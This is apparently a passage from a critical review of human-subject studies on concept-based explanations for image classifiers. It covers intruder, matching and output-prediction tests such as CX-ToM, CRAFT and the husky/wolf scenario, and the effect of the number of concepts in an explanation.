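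| Elisha and colleagues | ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| | ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| | MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

ACE, which had scored 99% in its own intruder test, did far worse here. The different chance levels of the two tests don't explain the drop. If people know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guess the rest, with a chance level of $c$, their expected score is $p=k+(1-k)c$, and so

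$$k=\frac{p-c}{1-c}.$$

Correcting for guesses gives $(0.99-0.17)/0.83\approx 0.99$ for the intruder test. For matching, it gives $(0.43-0.20)/0.80\approx 0.29$ in the first study and about 0.48 in the second, so the gap between the two tests widens. The matching figures may still be too high, because participants in the first study could select up to three collages when unsure, and someone who picks three of five at random will include the right one 60% of the time.

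ACE's results also differ by 15 percentage points between the two studies, although both used the same protocol and type of network. They selected their classes differently, which may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, 70% for HU-MCD and 72% for ConEx don't show which method is better, and only comparisons within each study are very informative.

In the later study, Elisha and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 for the 24-point difference between ACE and MCD, which looks odd because Grobrügge and colleagues report 0.029 for a 12-point difference with fewer people. Twice the difference in a larger sample would normally give a much smaller p-value, unless the two teams ran different tests. The ranking is still plausible, since it matches the earlier one.

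MCD's results show why it isn't enough to ask people whether they recognise a concept. In the first study, participants found half of its concepts recognisable but matched only 31% of the images. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD often returns several very similar concepts for one class, so people can make sense of each one without being able to tell them apart. Consistent with this, participants' descriptions of the same MCD concept were barely more alike (0.41) than their descriptions of different ones (0.38). When the researchers counted only concepts whose description was unique within a question, MCD's share of recognisable concepts fell from 50% to 38%, and HU-MCD's from 67% to 61%.

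### Where the clearer concepts come from

HU-MCD divides images into segments using the Segment Anything Model, a program trained on outlines drawn by people. The segments therefore tend to follow the edges of things people already have words for, and Grobrügge and colleagues credit this for the better scores. HU-MCD still groups the segments by how the classifier represents them, so it can find unexpected concepts. For the class "tailed frog", one concept was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in the photographs.

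ConEx relies even more on human vocabulary, since its concepts begin as words. A language model lists attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "thick tail" for golden retrievers, and another program locates them in the images. ConEx then drops attributes that appear too rarely or overlap too little with the object itself. Unsurprisingly, people can recognise and describe those that remain. But a language model is unlikely to list human hands as an attribute of frogs, and the overlap filter would probably remove them if it did. A method can score well on intelligibility partly by leaving out the strange things a classifier has learned, which are often what a user most needs to know.

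### Ratings instead of answers

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, asked people to rate concepts rather than answer questions about them. FaCT is a classifier that computes its labels from discovered concepts, which all classes share. The researchers sampled 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late one, and illustrated each with the ten images that activated it most. For comparison, they added 60 individual channels, the raw units of a similar network. Thirty-eight volunteers each rated 46 of these image sets from 1 to 5 for interpretability and consistency. Some saw a FaCT concept with its input attribution, an extra picture under each image that highlights the part that activated the concept, and others saw the same concept without it.

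The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the raw channels. Highlighting also helped, mostly with simple early-layer patterns, where it added about half a point on average. Highlights may help because they can rule out a wrong guess. In an example from the instructions, all the images contain something black, but the highlights cover only part of the black area, which suggests that "black" is the wrong name for the concept.

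The half-point gain is probably an overestimate, though. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' plot compares only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlights. With 38 volunteers in ten groups, about four people rated each version of a concept, so some concepts will have scored that low only because their raters were strict. A second group would tend to rate those concepts higher even if it saw the same images. The researchers' most striking examples, including a background concept that gained three points, are the largest gains they found, so they are the most likely to be partly due to chance.

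Ratings also have no correct answer to check against, so a volunteer who gives a concept 5 may have misunderstood it completely. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the ratings of late-layer concepts with an automatic score, for which a separate vision network measures how alike the highlighted regions are. The two rankings correlated positively for all 38 volunteers, and strongly (above 0.7) for 20 of them. This supports the ratings as a measure of visual consistency. But the automatic score doesn't measure how a concept affects the label, so the correlation also suggests that volunteers were mainly judging whether the pictures looked alike.

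Ready-made names create a similar problem, because people may agree with any name that sounds plausible. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a safeguard. Participants judged whether one concept was an example of a broader one, and some questions used randomly drawn names, which someone who agrees with everything would also approve.

### A concept that everyone can name

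Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs "police van", and 80 of them really show police vans. The other 20 show ambulances and delivery vans. An algorithm discovers two concepts for this class, tyres and the police logo. Everybody finds the intruder, matches new images correctly and writes "tyre" or "police logo", so both concepts get perfect scores on all three tests. With invented counts, they appear in the photographs as follows:

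| | Right labels (80) | Wrong labels (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre visible | 76 | 19 |
| Police logo visible | 72 | 4 |

A user who sees a tyre in the photograph learns nothing about whether the label is wrong. The chance of an error is

$$\frac{19}{76+19}=20\%,$$

exactly what it was before the user looked. A missing logo is far more informative. It is missing from 8 photographs with right labels and 16 with wrong ones, so the chance of an error rises to 16 in 24, or 67%. The difference lies entirely in how the concepts relate to the classifier's mistakes, and the participants in an intruder, matching or naming test never see a mistake, or even a label.

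A name that fits the collage may also fail to fit other images that activate the concept. A collage contains the images that activate a concept most, and images that activate it less can look quite different. De Santis and colleagues show a photograph of a turtle that activated a concept otherwise seemingly activated only by trucks. The concept counted against "turtle", the correct label, and a user who had sensibly named it "trucks" would have had no reason to expect it in a photograph of a turtle.

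These tests are still worth running because every other benefit depends on people recognising the concepts, so low scores are informative. Participants recognised about two thirds of HU-MCD's concepts, so a typical user would not recognise about three in an explanation with ten. The problem can be worse outside these studies. In an experiment with pictures of synthetic animals, participants failed to interpret the discovered concepts. Even people who can recognise each concept on its own overlook more of them as the number of concepts grows.

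This argument supports matching tests more than naming tests. The FaCT study's instructions included a pattern that is easy to see but hard to describe, and a user could look for such a pattern in a photograph without naming it.

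## Learning to predict a classifier's successes and failures

People can name a concept or find an intruder without learning how the classifier uses it. Two research programmes tested whether people can learn this too, by having them study images with the classifier's labels and explanations, then predict its labels for new images without explanations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) hid the explanations during the test because an explanation can give the label away. If a saliency map encoded the label in its colours, participants could predict perfectly without learning how the classifier works.

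This design measures what people learn from one image and apply to the next. It does not capture benefits that people get only while they can see the explanation, such as noticing that a concept bottleneck model has missed the stripes on a particular bird.

### Why a goat and not a sheep?

In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain why a classifier chose one label rather than another by identifying a fault-line, the smallest set of concepts to add or remove so that the classifier gives the other label. For example, adding stripes changes the label from "dog" to "thylacine" (an extinct striped marsupial), and removing bumps changes it from "toad" to "frog". Changing "goat" to "sheep" requires adding wool and removing the beard and horns.

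The program discovers the concepts itself. It collects image regions that strongly influence each class, groups those with similar activations, and uses TCAV's directional derivatives to find out which groups matter for which class. Then it searches for a small set of changes. Let $\delta_{pred}$ list the concepts of the current class, with $-1$ for each one removed and 0 for each one kept, and let $\delta_{alt}$ list the concepts of the alternative class, with 1 for each one added. The program minimises

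$$\alpha D+\beta\lVert\delta_{pred}\rVert_1+\lambda\lVert\delta_{alt}\rVert_1,\qquad D=\max\{g_{pred}(I')-g_{alt}(I'),\,-\tau\}$$

where $g_{pred}(I')$ and $g_{alt}(I')$ are the scores of the two classes after the changes, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. $D$ falls as the alternative label catches up, and stops falling once it leads by $\tau$. The other two terms count the changes, which discourages unnecessary ones.

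Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a photograph scores 8 for goat and 5 for sheep. Removing the horns or the beard lowers the goat score by 1 each, and adding wool raises the sheep score by 1.5. If both the horns and beard are removed, goat still leads by 6 to 5. If only one of them is removed and wool is added, goat leads by 7 to 6.5. All three changes together put sheep ahead by 6.5 to 6, so the fault-line must include all three.

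The program makes these changes in the network's activations without producing a picture of a woolly goat, so nobody checks whether the classifier would label such a picture "sheep".

A classifier with many classes has too many pairs of labels for a user to study, so CX-ToM also chooses which pair to explain. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to represent what somebody else believes. The program contrasts "woman" with "deer" if the user doubts that the classifier can recognise people at all, but with "man" if the user only doubts that it can tell women from men. CX-ToM learned to choose through conversations with 15 people. It received a reward when a user correctly answered a question about the features the classifier relies on, and the reward was higher for shorter conversations.

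For the main experiment, Akula and colleagues used a standard ImageNet network, 80 of its classes and 57 discovered concepts. They had removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they found no automatic way to do it, so participants saw cleaner explanations than the algorithm produces on its own.

The researchers recruited 150 non-experts from their institution's psychology subject pool and 60 people who had trained image classifiers. They randomly divided each sample into eleven groups, with 12 non-experts or 5 experts per group. One group saw only the classifier's labels. Eight others also saw explanations from existing methods, including TCAV and five kinds of saliency map. The last two groups saw fault-lines, one with and one without the program's choice of the most useful pair. Everybody first studied 25 images in a familiarisation phase. In the testing phase, they predicted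 the label the classifier would give to each of eight images, shown without labels or explanations.

### What "justified trust" adds up

Akula and colleagues call their measure justified trust. They take the share of the classifier's successes that a person expects to be successes, and add the share of its failures that the person expects to be failures. If $a$ and $r$ are these two shares, then

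$$\text{justified trust}=a+r.$$

Persons A and B from the earlier example both judged 80 of 100 labels correctly, but A's justified trust is 95% + 20% = 115%, while B, who caught far more errors, gets 82.5% + 70% = 152.5%. The sum is a better measure than overall accuracy in that it shows this difference. Somebody who always expects success gets 100% + 0% = 100%, which is no better than flipping a coin.

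People with the same sum can still make different kinds of mistakes. Someone who catches 95% of the errors but rejects four out of five correct labels would also score 115%, the same as A. An explanation that only makes people more suspicious will raise $r$ and lower $a$, possibly without changing the total. We would need both numbers to know whether people had learned when to trust the classifier.

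Akula and colleagues did report them separately in another experiment. There, 120 people predicted which human body parts a program would detect in photographs, after explanations that revealed selected areas of a blurred picture. Both shares improved more than with answers alone or with saliency maps. But for the image classifier, where they tested TCAV and fault-lines, they give only one score:

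| What participants studied | Score, non-experts | Score, experts | Usefulness rating by non-experts (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 21.4% | 28.1% | – |
| Grad-CAM (saliency map) | 29.2% | 39.1% | 3.2 |
| LIME (saliency map) | 46.1% | 42.1% | 4.2 |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% | 3.2 |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% | 70.5% | 6.6 |
| Fault-lines chosen for the user | 72.1% | 74.5% | 6.5 |

Non-experts who studied TCAV explanations scored 28 points higher than those who saw only labels, a difference Akula and colleagues report as significant. Experts gained almost as much, 27 points, so people apparently didn't need machine-learning knowledge to benefit. But among non-experts, TCAV beat LIME, which highlights image regions, by less than 4 points, which is very little with 12 people per group. The evidence that TCAV helps more than no explanation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that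 concepts help more than highlighted regions.

Fault-lines did much better than either. Nearly all the improvement came from the fault-lines themselves, since letting the program choose the pair added only 3 points.

How much these scores show about errors depends on what they measure, which is hard to establish. They can't be the sum that Akula and colleagues define, because random guessing should score about 100% on that definition, and they report 6.6% for random guessing. Picking one of fifteen labels at random would give roughly that figure, which fits the task of identifying the classifier's label, so the scores seem to measure how well people predict the classifier's output.

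Even on that reading, some of the numbers are inconsistent. Twelve people with eight images each give 96 answers, so the share of correct answers could be 71.9% or 72.9% but not 72.1%. The reported standard deviation of 1.1 points is also too small. Each person's score must be a multiple of 12.5 points, so twelve people who average 72% must have a standard deviation of at least 5. Missing answers or a different scoring method might explain this. The large differences between groups may well be real, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

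The score for people who saw only labels is also puzzling. Someone who names what is in the photograph will match every label that the classifier gets right. To score only 21%, participants must have seen mostly images that the classifier got wrong, or classes that they couldn't tell apart. Akula and colleagues don't report how many of the eight test images the classifier misclassified.

Fault-lines may also have succeeded for a simpler reason. Each one names a second class, so participants learn which labels are likely alternatives to each other. This could help them guess labels even if they ignored the concepts. Adding a group that saw the classifier's label and the alternative label, but no concepts, would have tested this.

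Akula and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other networks, and fault-lines again did best. With ResNet-50, a deeper network, non-experts scored 42.2% with TCAV, 26.9% with LIME and 58.3% with fault-lines chosen for them. TCAV's lead over LIME was much larger here, but each group had only four non-experts. In all these experiments, the people who developed CX-ToM also chose the images, cleaned up the concepts and ran the test.

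### Scores and trust ratings

Akula and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in the classifier from 0 to 9. Groups that scored higher mostly reported more trust. The exception was non-experts who saw saliency maps from three methods (CAM, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad), who scored between 3 and 16 points higher than those who saw only labels but reported less trust in the classifier.

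That isn't necessarily bad. If the classifier was wrong on many of the images, people who understood it better should have trusted it less.

Satisfaction with the explanations was an even poorer guide. In Akula and colleagues' study, non-experts predicted the classifier at least as well after studying TCAV as after studying LIME, but they rated TCAV lower on confidence, usefulness, detail, understandability and sufficiency, the five questions they were asked. This is possibly because LIME highlights part of the photograph people are looking at, while a TCAV score is just a number about a class.

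A smaller experiment tested more directly whether people can tell a good classifier from a bad one. Participants saw labels and explanations from two networks, ResNet-50 and the older, less accurate AlexNet, and decided which was more reliable. The researchers chose only images that both networks had labelled correctly, which made the test useful because participants had to judge from the explanations rather than from visible mistakes. Participants picked ResNet-50 with both types of explanation, but their average confidence was 7.7 out of 9 with CX-ToM and 4.9 with TCAV. With four people per group, though, the experiment is closer to a pilot study than to evidence that concept explanations reveal unreliable models.

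### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues designed a test that works with any kind of explanation and first applied it to six saliency methods. The test has three scenarios, each with two possible labels.

The first classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves. The researchers trained it on a biased set of photos, so it relied on the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. The second distinguishes the leaves of two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, which people can't tell apart by shape. It uses fine details such as the leaf's veins and edge. The third is a standard ImageNet network that often confuses red foxes with kit foxes, and participants have to work out why.

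For the huskies and foxes, Colin and colleagues chose images so that the classifier mislabeled half of them. A participant who ignored the classifier and named the true animal would therefore score 50%. In output prediction tests without this balance, participants can predict an accurate classifier's labels just by knowing the right answers. The researchers didn't balance the leaf images this way because they didn't expect online workers to know the plant families.

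In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images. The five examples stayed available so that nobody had to remember them. Participants never saw the true labels. One group saw no explanations. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, unrelated to the classifier, to test whether people simply pay more attention when they get some kind of explanation.

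The study collected data from 1,150 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, but the analyses cover only the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz and several attention checks. The results therefore describe people who were willing and able to follow the instructions, which may not be true of every user.

The utility score compares people who studied explanations with people who studied only labels. If $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ images with explanations, $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same images without them, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's label, then

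$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x))}.$$

Colin and colleagues combine the three sessions into one utility score. For huskies and wolves, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the labels in the three sessions, an average of 82.5%. Without explanations, the figures were 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. Dividing the averages gives $82.5/61.6\approx 1.34$, which matches the published score. A score of 1 means explanations made no difference, and a lower score means people did worse with them.

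Three of the six saliency methods significantly improved predictions for the huskies and wolves, and three did so for the leaves. None helped with the foxes. The irrelevant maps scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in the three scenarios, so simply showing an explanation doesn't seem to have helped.

Colin and colleagues then investigated why saliency maps failed on the foxes. Unlike in the other scenarios, the highlighted regions of the two classes looked very similar. The maps weren't noticeably less faithful to the classifier or more complicated than in those scenarios. The researchers suggested that people needed to know which features the classifier used, such as a particular ear shape, as well as where they were in the image.

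### How CRAFT did on the same test

Concept explanations should provide this. Fel and colleagues ran the same test with CRAFT, which discovers concepts through matrix factorisation and shows them as image crops with heatmaps of where they appear. They also tested ACE and a version of CRAFT without the heatmaps. The table gives the average share of labels that participants predicted correctly over the three sessions, with the utility score in brackets.

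| What participants studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best saliency method in that scenario | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

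After studying at most 15 images, people predicted nearly all of the classifier's labels for huskies and wolves. But concepts alone helped barely more than the best saliency map, and most of CRAFT's advantage appeared only when people also saw where the concepts were in the photographs. Knowing that the classifier responds to snow and seeing the snow highlighted seem to help more together than either does alone.

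For the leaves, CRAFT beat the best saliency method by only one point. The utility scores of 1.53 for the huskies and wolves and 1.15 for the leaves somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two scenarios. People who saw only labels already did well on the leaves, so a perfect score there would give a utility of only 1.33. CRAFT achieved 86% of the largest possible gain for the huskies and wolves and 44% for the leaves.

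The fox results are the bigger problem for concept explanations. Colin and colleagues had attributed the failure of saliency maps to missing information about what the classifier detects. CRAFT supplied at least some of that information, but people did worse with it than with labels alone, and worse still with ACE. The 52% they scored with CRAFT is about what they would have scored by naming the true species and ignoring the classifier.

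Crops of fox ears and fur may have been no more informative than highlighted ears and fur, since people still had to work out what distinguished one set from the other. There may also be no simple rule in terms of visible concepts that describes the network's mistakes. In the husky scenario there is such a rule, because the network labels animals in snow as wolves.

### Predicting a label and expecting an error

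In none of these scenarios did participants say whether a label was wrong. They only predicted what it would be. But because half of the husky and wolf labels were wrong, the scores still reveal something about errors. If $a$ is the share of right labels that people predicted and $r$ the share of wrong ones, their overall score is

$$s=\frac{a+r}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=2s-a\ge 2s-1.$$

With $s=94.5\%$, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations must have predicted at least 89% of the wrong labels, even if they predicted every right one. The minimum is 42% for ACE and 23% for labels alone. The true figures could be much higher, but Fel and colleagues don't report predictions for right and wrong labels separately.

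A person can predict a wrong label without recognising that it is wrong. Someone who has learned that the classifier associates snow with wolves will predict "wolf" for a husky in the snow, but they must also recognise the husky to know that the label is a mistake. Many people can do this, so the husky result is decent evidence that concept explanations can help non-experts anticipate a classifier's failures. With the leaves, a person who doesn't know the plant families can learn to predict the classifier perfectly and still not know when it is wrong. As Chen and colleagues pointed out, people need knowledge of the task as well as of the model.

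Only the fox scenario was meant to represent failures of an ordinary classifier, one without a bias that researchers had deliberately built in. Concept explanations did not help in that scenario.

### How far to trust the comparison

Many of the same researchers developed both CRAFT and the test. Thomas Fel was a lead researcher on both projects, and Julien Colin, Rémi Cadène and Thomas Serre also worked on both. In the original study they tested saliency methods, none of them their own, but in the later one they evaluated their own method. However, they kept the earlier study's procedure, which limited their freedom to design a test that would favour CRAFT, and they published the scenario in which CRAFT failed.

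Fel and colleagues describe the improvement in the two successful scenarios as significant. But the scores for labels alone and for saliency maps are identical to those in the earlier study, so they evidently reused the old groups, and participants were not randomly assigned to CRAFT or to labels alone. The requirements for taking part had also changed slightly, from 10,000 completed tasks to 5,000 for workers without a special qualification. These differences seem unlikely to have produced the 33-point gain for the huskies. They could easily produce a one-point gap, so the results for the leaves give no good reason to prefer CRAFT to a saliency map.

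The new groups were fairly small, with 22 to 32 people each. Fel and colleagues report 84 participants in the husky scenario, but the three group sizes they list add up to 76. This could be a typing error, and it wouldn't change the overall findings.

A larger concern is that CRAFT gives people more pictures to learn from. Each concept comes with crops from other images that received the same label, while people who saw only labels had five examples per session. If several crops from "wolf" photographs show snow, some participants might have discovered the classifier's rule from the same number of ordinary photographs. The irrelevant saliency maps don't control for this because they add no new images, but a group that saw additional labelled photographs would have.

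In Fel and colleagues' test of CRAFT's concepts, 37 laypeople tried to find the intruder among five image crops. They succeeded 61% of the time, or 67% when CRAFT had split the concepts into more specific ones. Guessing would give 20%, but the remaining errors suggest that many of the concepts were unclear. People still predicted the husky classifier well, which suggests that an explanation can work even if some of its concepts are confusing, as long as the concept that determines the label is obvious.

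### Later versions of the test

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same CRAFT evaluation, with the same group sizes, and is not a replication with new participants.

*VisionLogic* (2025) compares ACE, CRAFT and a new concept method in an experiment that follows the procedure of Colin and colleagues, with new participants recruited through Prolific. In the husky scenario, 161 people passed the screening, including 35 who studied CRAFT's explanations and 25 who saw only labels. Recruiting new groups for every condition avoids the main weakness of the CRAFT comparison. The experiment isn't an exact replication, because participants saw the concepts from ACE and CRAFT marked with boxes, which may be less informative than CRAFT's heatmaps, and another pair of classes replaced the leaves, whose original images were no longer available. Here too, the researchers compared their own method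 with its competitors.

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues kept the study-then-predict sequence but replaced the people with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which replicates and extends *ConSim*, cites the experiment with huskies, leaves and foxes as an example of a human study that is hard to scale. But testing a language model can't show whether a person who has just learned that the classifier associates snow with wolves will remember to check the background.

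## How many concepts people can use

In the husky test, one concept, snow, determined most of the labels. Explanations of ordinary classifiers usually involve more concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes an explanation in which the label "bedroom" depends on 37 weighted concepts, from bed (+4.2) and coffee table (−1.5) down to flower (−0.1). Koh and colleagues' bird classifier used 112 attributes, and some methods use more than a thousand.

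To use a concept-based explanation, a person has to find the concepts in the picture and then work out what prediction they imply. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people find the concepts as the list gets longer, and had a computer work out the prediction.

### Ticking concepts in a photograph

The classifier sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. To explain it, the researchers trained a linear model to reproduce its labels from a list of the objects in each photograph, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts down. Each scene gets a constant and a weight for every concept, and the scene with the highest total is the one the explanation predicts. The instructions for participants used this example:

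$$s_{\text{golf course}}=3.71+2.61\,\text{grass}-1.94\,\text{building}+1.85\,\text{sky}-1.75\,\text{wall}+1.03\,\text{person}-0.87\,\text{road}$$

A concept counts as 1 if it is in the photograph and 0 if not. A photograph with only grass and sky scores $3.71+2.61+1.85=8.17$.

Missing a single concept can change the predicted label. A second photograph in the instructions contains a building, sky, a person and a road. It scores 3.78 for golf course and 5.83 for street, so the explanation predicts "street". The building lowers the golf course score by 1.94, so someone who overlooks it would calculate 5.72 for golf course. They would also leave out whatever the building adds to the street score, and if that is more than 0.11, golf course would score higher.

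The 125 participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average, between having heard of a few ideas and knowing the basics. Each person worked with one type of explanation. In three of the groups, people saw a photograph, a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the explanations for four scenes. They ticked the concepts they could see, watched the four scores change, and chose the scene they thought the classifier would predict. Letters replaced the scenes' names, so people could not skip the explanations and choose by recognising the scene in the photograph.

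For each scene label, the fourth group saw ten example photographs that the classifier had given that label, but no concepts. The test of CRAFT had no such control.

Most participants worked through ten photographs. With 32 concepts, this took too long and was overwhelming, so the researchers gave each person in that group only five photographs and recruited twice as many people. The table shows averages, except for time, with standard deviations in brackets.

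| Explanation | People | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% (27.7) | 17.4 s | 64.8% (23.9) |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% (28.5) | 27.5 s | 63.2% (26.9) |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% (24.9) | 46.2 s | 63.6% (22.2) |
| Ten example images per scene | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% (30.2) |

### Longer lists, more missed concepts

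Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of the concepts in the photograph, and with 32 they missed 43%. If the standard deviations describe differences between people, the increase in the share missed between 8 and 32 concepts is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The changes from 8 to 16 and from 16 to 32 are too small to be reliable on their own.

People may have missed more concepts on the long list because they hurried, spending about 1.4 seconds per concept compared with 2.2 on the short list. But the concepts also differed. One of the lists of 32 includes wall, sky and road, but also ashcan, bucket, pedestal and spotlight, which are easy to overlook in a photograph even when the list is short. The averages don't separate these two possible causes.

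They also leave out concepts that people ticked but that weren't in the photograph. "Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in the photograph that a person ticked, so somebody who ticked every box would score 100%. But wrongly ticking "building" distorts the sum as much as wrongly leaving it unticked.

Accuracy at predicting the output stayed at about 64% with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, although recognition of the concepts fell by 15 points. Because each scene's score is a weighted sum, a person can miss a concept and still rank the scenes correctly. If a photograph contained four of the eight concepts and a person had a 71.7% chance of spotting each one independently, they would find all four only $0.717^4\approx 26\%$ of the time. The predictions were right far more often than that, so many mistakes must have left the ranking unchanged. Many of the concepts on a longer list also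 matter less. In one explanation with 32 concepts, missing a bag changes the score by 0.26 and missing a spotlight changes it by 0.04.

### Concepts against example photographs

With eight concepts, output prediction was 4.8 points better than with example photographs. The standard error of this difference, for two groups of 25 people, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{23.9^2}{25}+\frac{30.2^2}{25}}\approx 7.7\ \text{points},$$

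which is larger than the difference itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't specify whether their standard deviations describe people or photographs. If they describe the 50 photographs, the standard error is about 5.5, and the conclusion is the same.

The researchers conclude that concept explanations offer "little to no advantage" over examples. That describes the averages fairly but is a bit strong as a conclusion, because with a standard error of 7.7, the data are consistent with concepts being anywhere from 10 points worse to 20 points better. The study would have needed about 500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.8 points. It does show that people with examples needed only two thirds of the time that people with eight concepts did.

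The comparison is also less direct because the two figures were calculated differently. For the example group, the 60.0% comes from the scenes that people chose. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the prediction from the boxes that people had ticked, taking the scene with the highest score. The 64.8% therefore measures how good the ticks were when a computer did the arithmetic. We can't infer from it whether people understood the weights, or whether they would have predicted as well with the same explanation on paper.

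The choice of photographs also made the task easier. The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation, given the correct concepts, predicts the same scene as the classifier, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly was certain to score 100%. This was reasonable, because they were studying how the length of an explanation affects people rather than how accurate the explanation is. On ordinary photographs, the explanation and the classifier can disagree. If they agreed on 70% of photographs (an invented figure), people who ticked concepts as accurately as the eight-concept group would predict the label correctly about $0.70\times 65\%\approx 45\%$ of the time, plus a few cases in which a mistake happened to lead to the right answer.

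None of this measures how well people predict a classifier's errors. A participant who correctly predicts "Scene B" doesn't know what Scene B is, so they can't judge whether the label fits the photograph. If the scenes had been named, participants could have compared the label with the photograph, but they could also have guessed the label without using the explanation.

### Where the limit of 32 comes from

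Ramaswamy and colleagues say their study reveals an upper bound of 32 concepts, "beyond which the explanations are much less practically useful". No group worked with more than 32, however, so the study did not measure how useful longer explanations are. As the number of concepts rose to 32, recognition fell and the task took longer, but output prediction stayed the same, so these results do not identify 32 as the point at which explanations stop working.

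The limit is based largely on participants' stated preferences. After the main task, they saw bar charts of how often explanations with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts match the classifier's label, and chose the length they preferred. Sixteen concepts was the most common choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Another 6% chose 64, so about 12% must have chosen 4. These answers could equally justify a limit of 16, since almost three quarters of participants wanted no more than that.

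The number of concepts participants chose depends on the charts they were shown. One participant preferred 16 because adding more improved correctness only slightly, but the gain might have been larger with a different classifier. Another chose 32 as "the most correct", although 64 was available and participants were told that explanations with more concepts generally match the classifier better. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations than other users. Preferences can also be a poor guide to performance, as in the study of meals by Buçinca and colleagues.

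An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found a similar pattern using written rules instead of images. Longer explanations clearly slowed people down but had much less effect on accuracy. People seem to compensate for a longer explanation by spending more time on it, at least when they are paid to finish the task, whereas someone identifying a bird on a phone may stop reading.

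### Fewer concepts in the model or on the screen

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, credit the study with driving the development of CBMs that use only a few concepts for each decision. Researchers now also report the number of concepts used per decision when they compare models. For example, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, propose counting the concepts that contribute to each decision.

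Information leakage is a second reason to keep the number of concepts low. When a bottleneck leaks, the most important concepts may contribute less to the label than all the others combined.

Designers can hide concepts from an explanation much more easily than they can remove them from the model, but hidden concepts still affect the prediction. Suppose a concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses 100 concepts, and an app displays only the top five to keep the list short enough to read. Those five together add 4 points to the score for species A, while the other 95 add 6 points to the score for species B. A user who checks the five displayed concepts and finds them all correct will still expect the model to predict A, when it predicts B.

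Removing concepts from the model itself lowers its accuracy, though perhaps not by much. The model in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) was only slightly more accurate with 50 or 100 concepts, or with all available ones, than with 30. The gain was largest on Places365, the scene dataset used to train Ramaswamy and colleagues' classifier. But 30 concepts is still a lot for people to use. It is nearly as many as in the longest list that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, where people took 46 seconds per photograph and missed over 40% of the concepts.

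An explanation that lists only a few concepts can still list the wrong ones. Panousis and Marcos argue that a model can be accurate with only a few active concepts even when those concepts aren't in the image, so a low count doesn't make an explanation trustworthy.

### Coarse and fine concepts

How many concepts an explanation needs depends partly on how finely it distinguishes between similar objects. The list with the ashcan and the bucket has separate entries for car, van and truck, for pot and flowerpot, and for stairs and stairway. Merging these would shorten the list and spare people some fine distinctions. A person who sees a geranium on a balcony may well tick "pot" and not "flowerpot", which would count as a mistake.

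Merging concepts can also discard the most important information. In the explanation for one of the four scenes, "skyscraper" has a weight of −2.73, the largest in magnitude of any concept. If the researchers had replaced it with "building", the explanation could no longer distinguish a tower block from a cottage, although the classifier apparently does.

Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021) studied this trade-off in *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models*. They developed a procedure for collecting a dataset's concepts from people, then tested explanations with coarser or finer concepts. Online workers estimated the model's predictions better when the concepts struck a balance between coarse and fine. Like Ramaswamy and colleagues, they measured whether people could predict the model's output, not whether people noticed its errors. The right balance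 presumably depends on the classes. Broad concepts such as "furniture" and "vehicle" are enough to tell a bedroom from a street, but two species of sparrow may differ only in the colour of an eyebrow.

Nobody chooses the level of detail of discovered concepts in advance. Laypeople found CRAFT's concepts slightly easier to recognise after Fel and colleagues split them, but each split gives users more concepts to look at.

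### Sums, trees and lists that people can explore

People may not have to check every concept in an explanation. With a weighted sum, they do, because any concept can change the total. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a label. A tree three questions deep can contain seven different concepts, but a person checks only three of them for any one image.

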